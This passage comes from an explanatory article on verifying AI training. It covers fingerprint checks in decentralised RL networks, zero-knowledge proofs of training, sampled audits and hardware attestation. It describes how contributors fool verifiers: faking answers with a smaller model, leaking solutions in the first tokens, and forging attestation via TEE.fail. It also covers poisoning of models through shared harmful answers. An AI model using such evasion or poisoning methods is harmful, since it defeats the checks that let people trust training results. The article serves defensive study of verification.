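Ong and colleagues found no false alarms and no missed cheats. However, they chose the limits after analysing errors from these same experiments, so the error rates may be higher elsewhere. In the GPU comparison, they tested only 400 prompts on each of three models, and even with no false alarms in 1,200 answers, the true rate could be as high as about 0.25 percent. They say that 8-bit arithmetic is harder to distinguish from 16-bit, and that slight changes to the weights or prompt are harder to detect.

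In *VeriLLM* (2025), a related approach, the provider commits to its intermediate results with a Merkle tree before a random draw picks the parts to check. The paper puts the overhead of verification at about 1 percent.

### Right fingerprint, wrong answer

A fingerprint proves that the correct model has read an answer, but another model may have written it. A contributor can generate text with a small model, run the large model over it once, and submit a valid fingerprint. Jaghouar and colleagues therefore also check how likely the large model was to choose each token. If many tokens have a probability near zero, a different model probably wrote them. An answer must also reach the maximum length or end with a stop marker that had a probability above 0.1, so that contributors can't save work by cutting answers short. A fixed seed selects the problems, which prevents contributors from picking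 easy ones.

In the system Jaghouar and colleagues describe, a verifier checks a random part of each submission, usually within a minute, and only accepted answers go into training. Contributors who fail lose their deposit and their place in the run. But reported scores only have to lie within certain bounds, so a contributor who claims full marks for a wrong answer would pass that check. After two weeks of experiments, their model scored 78.8 on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, compared with 76.6 for the model they started from.

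The grail-v0 network uses a smaller fingerprint, and its verifier recomputes the scores. For each token it checks, the verifier takes the 32 largest numbers from the last layer, rounds them to a coarse scale, multiplies each by a random number and adds them up to get a result that fits into four bytes. It checks 16 tokens per answer and allows a small difference for rounding. According to templarresearch, 201 of 121,921 possible values are acceptable for each token, so guessing all 16 is as hard as guessing a 148-bit key. That figure assumes all values are equally likely, but sums of random terms cluster around zero, so someone who always guesses zero would be right for at least 1.3 percent of tokens. This reduces the figure to about 100 bits or less. Guessing would still be impractical, so a cheat would do better to run the real model on false text.

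Some contributors generated answers with a smaller model, as described above. Others changed the first few tokens to give away the solution, so the model no longer had to reason and its answers became much shorter. The developers responded by testing the token probabilities, both over the whole answer and at its beginning. The test mainly uses the tenth percentile, the value below which a tenth of the probabilities fall.

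This test produces some false alarms, so the verifier penalises a contributor only if many of its answers fail. A contributor that fails the fingerprint test is immediately banned for about two hours. templarresearch describes false alarms in that test as essentially nonexistent but gives no measured false-alarm rate for either test. Jaghouar and colleagues treat a second cluster of probabilities near zero as a sign of cheating, but the grail developers found that large models often produce one without any cheating. A verifier should therefore measure each model's normal pattern before it penalises anyone.

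The grail network pays contributors in proportion to the fourth power of their share of valid answers. Splitting the work equally between two accounts cuts the total payment to an eighth. But the best contributor produced over 7,000 answers in six minutes, while a single A100 running the standard program produced 128. Under this formula, the best contributor would earn about nine million times as much as the A100.

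In a run on the live network, a 1.5-billion-weight model's score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 12.7 to 47.6 percent. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) reports that later runs used the same fingerprint with 7-billion-weight models for mathematics and programming.

Unlike INTELLECT-2, grail-v0 trains on answers while the verifier is still checking them, so a false answer can influence the model for one six-minute window. The developers saw no lasting instability from this. The delay could still matter, because in the experiments in *Hail to the Thief* (2025), participants who shared harmful answers taught other models unwanted behaviour in as few as 20 rounds of training. Checking token probabilities or having another language model judge the answers blocked the tested attacks.

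## Cryptographic proofs and attested hardware

The checks described so far either repeat some of the training or examine its results. The verifier can avoid doing either if the trainer supplies evidence along with the model. One kind of evidence is a cryptographic proof that the training followed the agreed rule. Producing this proof takes far more computing than the training itself. The other kind is a statement signed by a chip that identifies the program it ran. This takes little extra computing, but the verifier has to trust the chip's maker and everyone who can physically reach the machine.

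### What a proof of training establishes

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the secrets behind it. In a proof of training, the statement is that applying a given training rule to the committed data produces the committed weights. The verifier sees only the commitments and the rule. As Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, the proof also shows that the training data matches its commitment, so a trainer can't commit to one dataset and train on another.

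An honest trainer's cryptographic proof passes verification, while a proof of a false claim has a negligible chance of passing. Unlike spot checks, these proofs protect against malicious trainers as well as lazy ones, because a single poisoned step makes the whole claim false.

### Turning training into arithmetic

Proof systems calculate in a finite field, usually the whole numbers up to some prime, where results wrap around on reaching the prime. With the prime 1,000,003, for example, −300 becomes 999,703. The trainer therefore has to express its weights as whole numbers. In the one-weight model, a weight of 2 is 200 hundredths. For the input 3 with correct output 9 and a learning rate of 0.01, a training step becomes

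error = 3 × 200 − 900 = −300

gradient = 2 × 3 × (−300) = −1,800

100 × new weight = 100 × 200 + 1,800 = 21,800

The new weight is 218 hundredths, or 2.18. The trainer has to prove that each of these equations holds.

Random numbers allow a verifier to check many equations at once. Freivalds' algorithm, a method for checking matrix products, shows the idea. Suppose a trainer claims that

A × B = C, with A = (1 2; 3 4), B = (5 6; 7 8) and C = (19 22; 43 50)

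where semicolons separate the rows. The verifier picks a random vector, say r = (2, 1), and calculates B × r = (16, 22), then A × (16, 22) = (60, 136). This matches C × r. If the trainer had reported 23 instead of 22, C × r would have been (61, 136). For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, this check takes about 50 million multiplications, compared with 69 billion for the product itself.

Most proofs of training use a related method called sumcheck, in which the verifier doesn't need to see the matrices. It checks a claim about a sum of 4,096 products in 12 short rounds, each with a random challenge. The trainer can derive the challenges by hashing its earlier messages, so the verifier doesn't have to be online.

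These methods need exact arithmetic. With floating-point numbers, A × (B × r) and C × r round at different points, so an honest trainer would fail the check. Existing systems prove training done in whole numbers on a fixed scale. Weights from an ordinary GPU run would not pass, so the client has to accept a model trained in fixed-scale arithmetic.

Anything other than addition and multiplication takes extra work. If the last line of the example had come to 21,850, the trainer would have had to round the weight to 218 and prove that the remainder, 50, lies between 0 and 99. ReLU, a common function that turns negative numbers into zero, poses a similar problem. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *zkDL*, have the trainer split each input into a size and a sign, where the sign is 1 for positive and 0 for negative numbers. Then

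input = size × (2 × sign − 1)

output = size × sign

For −3, the size is 3 and the sign is 0, so the output is 0. The same sign determines whether the gradient passes through. The trainer also has to prove that every sign is 0 or 1 and that no size is negative.

For more complicated functions, such as the exponentials in a language model's attention layers, the trainer proves that each input-output pair appears in a public table. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) splits each such input into five parts and looks up each part in a table with 65,536 entries.

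Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, give several reasons why proofs require so much computation and memory. Field elements can be 256 bits long, and multiplying two of them takes many ordinary operations. Until recently, provers also did not use a GPU's tensor cores. The trainer must account for every intermediate value as well as the weights. For one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-weight model, this takes about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, so the program handles one layer at a time to fit on an 80-gigabyte GPU.

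### Keeping the proof short

A separate proof for each of 78,000 steps would be a lot to store and check. Recursive proofs avoid this. The trainer first proves that step 1 was correct. Its second proof shows both that step 2 was correct and that the first proof was valid, so the trainer can discard the first. The trainer repeats this for each step, and the verifier needs only the last proof, which covers the whole run.

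Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues built such a system, called Kaizen, in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024). The proof is 1.36 megabytes and the verifier can check it in about a tenth of a second, however long the training run. The trainer still has to prove every step, and checking the previous proof adds to its work.

Sun and colleagues avoid recursion by stacking the same operation from many layers and training steps and proving the whole stack at once. The proof grows slowly with the number of steps, but the trainer has to store the intermediate values of all the stacked steps.

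### Progress so far

The first practical proofs of training, by Garg and colleagues in 2023, covered only logistic regression, a simple model without layers. Later systems cover deep networks, fine-tuning of language models and federated learning, which is the subject of *Falafel* by Bontekoe, Bootsma and colleagues (2026).

| System | Model | What the time covers | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
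| Garg and colleagues, 2023 | Logistic regression, about 1,000 weights | Whole run | 70 minutes |
| zkDL, 2023 | Eight-layer network, 10 million weights | One step, 64 pictures | Under 1 second |
| Kaizen, 2024 | VGG-11, an image classifier with 10 million weights | One step, 16 pictures | 15 to 22 minutes |
| zkLoRA, 2025 | Language models with 3 to 13 billion weights, LoRA only | One step, one example | 2 to 4 minutes, plus 3 to 9 for commitments |
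| Falafel, 2026 | LeNet, a small image classifier | One federated round | About 150 seconds |

The two figures for Kaizen come from different versions of the paper. The February 2024 preprint gives 22 minutes per step. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites the later conference version, with 882 seconds for the proof and 218 for the commitment, or about 18 minutes per step in total. The often-quoted 15 minutes leaves out the commitment.

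At 882 seconds per step, proving a run of 78,000 steps would take

78,000 × 882 s ≈ 68.8 million s ≈ 2.2 years

At 22 minutes per step, it would take 3.3 years. Even this is too low for the ResNet-20 run described earlier, because that run used batches of 128 pictures and Kaizen's held 16. Covering the same number of pictures would take eight times as many steps, or about 17 years at the faster rate.

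zkDL would finish 78,000 of its own steps in under 22 hours. It ran on a GPU and Kaizen ran on CPUs, and the networks also differ, so the gap doesn't show which method is better.

Liao and colleagues' system, later renamed VeriLoRA, proves the forward pass, the gradients and the weight update of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. But it covers only LoRA fine-tuning, which leaves the original weights unchanged. According to Xia and colleagues, proving a training step takes about a thousand times as long as running it. Proving three epochs over 100,000 examples would take 1.2 years for the smallest model, or 2.6 years if the trainer has to redo all the commitments for each example. Verifying each proof takes two to four seconds.

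Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) report only 17 to 31 seconds per LoRA step in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*. Xia and colleagues could not find the model size used, so these figures are hard to compare with the others.

Companies' claims need the same caution. Xia and colleagues list a blog post by the company Attestable that reports 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-weight model with proofs of its answers. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the post gives neither the proving time nor the name of the proof system, so the figure may be how fast the model generates text rather than how fast that text can be proved. In any case, proving an answer is much easier than proving training.

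Falafel is slow for such a small network, but it lets a hospital prove that it trained on its private records even if its update looks unlike everyone else's. The free-rider detectors could not handle that case. The proof for one round is 70 kilobytes and also covers the server's averaging. A trusted auditor has to vouch for the records, since a contributor could otherwise train correctly on invented ones.

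### Proving something about the finished model

A trainer can avoid proving every step by proving a property of the result. Liang and colleagues propose a scheme in which the trainer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the trainer proves the model's loss on them. They estimate that the proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for 13 billion, regardless of how long the training took. These figures are sums of measurements for separate operations on artificial inputs. The proof shows only that the model is useful, so a model trained by someone else would also pass.

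*Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) instead has the trainer prove that the weights are close to the best possible ones, however they were reached. In the one-weight model, the gradient on the two-example batch is 10w − 29. If a trainer delivers w = 2.88, the gradient is −0.2, so the weight is 0.2 / 10 = 0.02 away from the best value of 2.9. Checking the final weights this way rules out a trick that a proof of every step allows, in which the trainer picks a random seed that biases the model and then trains correctly. But the method works only for models with a single lowest point in their loss, which excludes deep networks.

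### A proposal for the largest training runs

Governments may want to check how much computing went into a large model without seeing its design. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, cite an estimate that existing proof methods would multiply the computing for such a run by about 500,000. Their proposal avoids this by proving only small random samples:

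1. Before training, the trainer publishes a joint commitment to its dataset, starting weights and a secret specification of the training step.
2. During training, its GPUs hash six sets of intermediate values per layer at every step and publish the hashes.
3. A device that belongs to the auditor hashes the traffic on the network cables between servers.
4. The auditor picks a step and some of the numbers calculated in it. The trainer repeats the step from stored weights and proves that these numbers are correct and match the earlier hashes.

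The network device provides evidence that the trainer doesn't control. Without it, a trainer could publish consistent hashes for a run that never took place. The device also exposes undeclared steps, because every step sends gradients over the network.

The proofs cover the GPU's floating-point arithmetic, at an estimated 90 small equations per multiplication and addition. Proving every matrix multiplication in one step of Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights, would take 1,024 GPUs about 175 years at the speed the proposal assumes. By sampling 4,605 numbers from each result, they would need seven hours, at a cost of about $14,000. If 1 percent of the numbers in a result are wrong, the sample misses them all with a probability of

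0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵ ≈ 10⁻²⁰

Sampling gives up the main advantage of a complete proof because it can miss small errors. If only one number in a million is wrong, the sample misses it 99.5 percent of the time. The auditor also has to pick the step that contains the error. For a run of 100,000 steps, the suggested budget of $326,000 pays for checking ten full steps and about 10,600 smaller checks. If only one step is poisoned, the ten full checks would include it in one of every 10,000 audits, and each smaller check covers only part of a step.

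Random checks work much better for limits on computing, because a trainer has to break the rules in many steps to exceed a limit by much. If a trainer secretly uses twice as much data as it declared, half of its steps use undeclared data, and seven random checks find at least one such step 99 percent of the time. Each proof also adds to a running total of the computing used, which must stay below the declared limit.

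Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect the trainer's costs to rise by 2 to 10 percent. They measured the largest part of this, the slowdown from deterministic software, on a 7-billion-weight model with eight GPUs. Most of the other figures are estimates. They allow 81 terabytes for storing the weights from the last 100 steps, but repeating a full step also requires the optimizer state. Storing Adam's two values per weight in FP32 as well would bring the total to about 405 terabytes.

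The paper lists 13 open problems and estimates that a working prototype is about three years away. The most serious problem is that nobody has yet produced a cryptographic proof of a full language model's gradient computation in floating-point arithmetic. The paper also says that nobody has done this for any network with a million weights, which overlooks Kaizen and zkDL, although those systems use whole numbers. The proposed equations assume standard IEEE 754 rounding after each addition. Badash and colleagues found that tensor cores round differently, so an honest trainer using an H100 would fail verification until someone writes equations for that chip.

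The auditor also needs to match the bytes on the cables with the numbers in the training step, but NVIDIA's communication software has no stable public format for those bytes. Traffic between GPUs in the same server never reaches the cables. Hardware faults would corrupt an estimated 100 to 1,000 results during a run of this size, and each would look like tampering. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training spread over several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token.

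### Programs that a chip vouches for

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor, designed so that even the machine's owner can't read or change what runs inside. To convince someone elsewhere, the chip produces an attestation report:

1. The verifier sends a new random number, so the trainer can't reuse an old report.
2. The chip combines this number with hashes of the software it loaded and signs the result with a secret key that never leaves the hardware.
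3. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with those of the software it expects.

A GPU's report identifies the chip and its firmware (the built-in software that controls it) and confirms that the protected mode is on. It doesn't identify the training program, which starts on the server's main processor and sends work to the GPU. The verifier therefore needs a report from that processor too, and the program must check the GPU's report before sending the GPU any data.

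The two reports together show which program started and on what hardware. As Akgül and colleagues point out, trusted hardware alone doesn't show which data a trainer used. For that, the program also has to hash the dataset, settings and final weights and have the chip sign those hashes. The verifier can then conclude that a known program turned this dataset into these weights. This would expose a company that promised differentially private training but left out the noise, because it would have to run a different program. The same method could also strengthen open runs such as Agora, which rely on contributors' software being genuine.

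Peng and colleagues rate the slowdown from trusted execution as generally low. Training on many GPUs is a harder case than most, because the chips constantly exchange gradients and must encrypt whatever leaves the protected area. A test on one GPU leaves out this traffic, so a client should ask for measurements from a cluster of the size it plans to use.

The larger difficulty is that the verifier must trust the manufacturer to design the chip properly and guard its certificates, and must rely on the firmware having no exploitable flaws. It must also trust whoever has the machine, often the trainer it wants to check. In 2025, academic researchers showed that someone who can open a server can bypass the protection by attaching inexpensive equipment to its memory. One of these attacks, TEE.fail, recovered keys that processors use to sign attestation reports. With such a key, a trainer could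 sign a report for training that never happened. Intel and AMD replied that their protections are not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind.

Attestation is more convincing from a guarded data centre whose operator has no stake in the result than from a volunteer's own machine. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues add that rival governments may not want to rely on the few companies that make chips that support attestation. They estimate that special verification chips would take six to ten years to develop and install.

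A company that advertises verified training on attested machines should publish the program's source code, the hash a verifier should expect, and an explanation of how the signed report covers the data and the final weights. Without these, a customer can confirm only that some program ran on a genuine chip.

### Poisoned data and harmful instructions

A valid proof or attestation report doesn't show that the agreed data and program are harmless, and neither does a full audit of Open-1B. A zero-knowledge proof also makes poisoned documents harder to find than in Open-1B, because the verifier can't search the data.

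Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest proving that a public classifier flags less than a certain share of a random sample of the data. This could show that a dataset contains little of some unwanted kind of text, but it would probably miss a handful of poisoned documents, because a random sample is unlikely to include them and the classifier may not recognise them.
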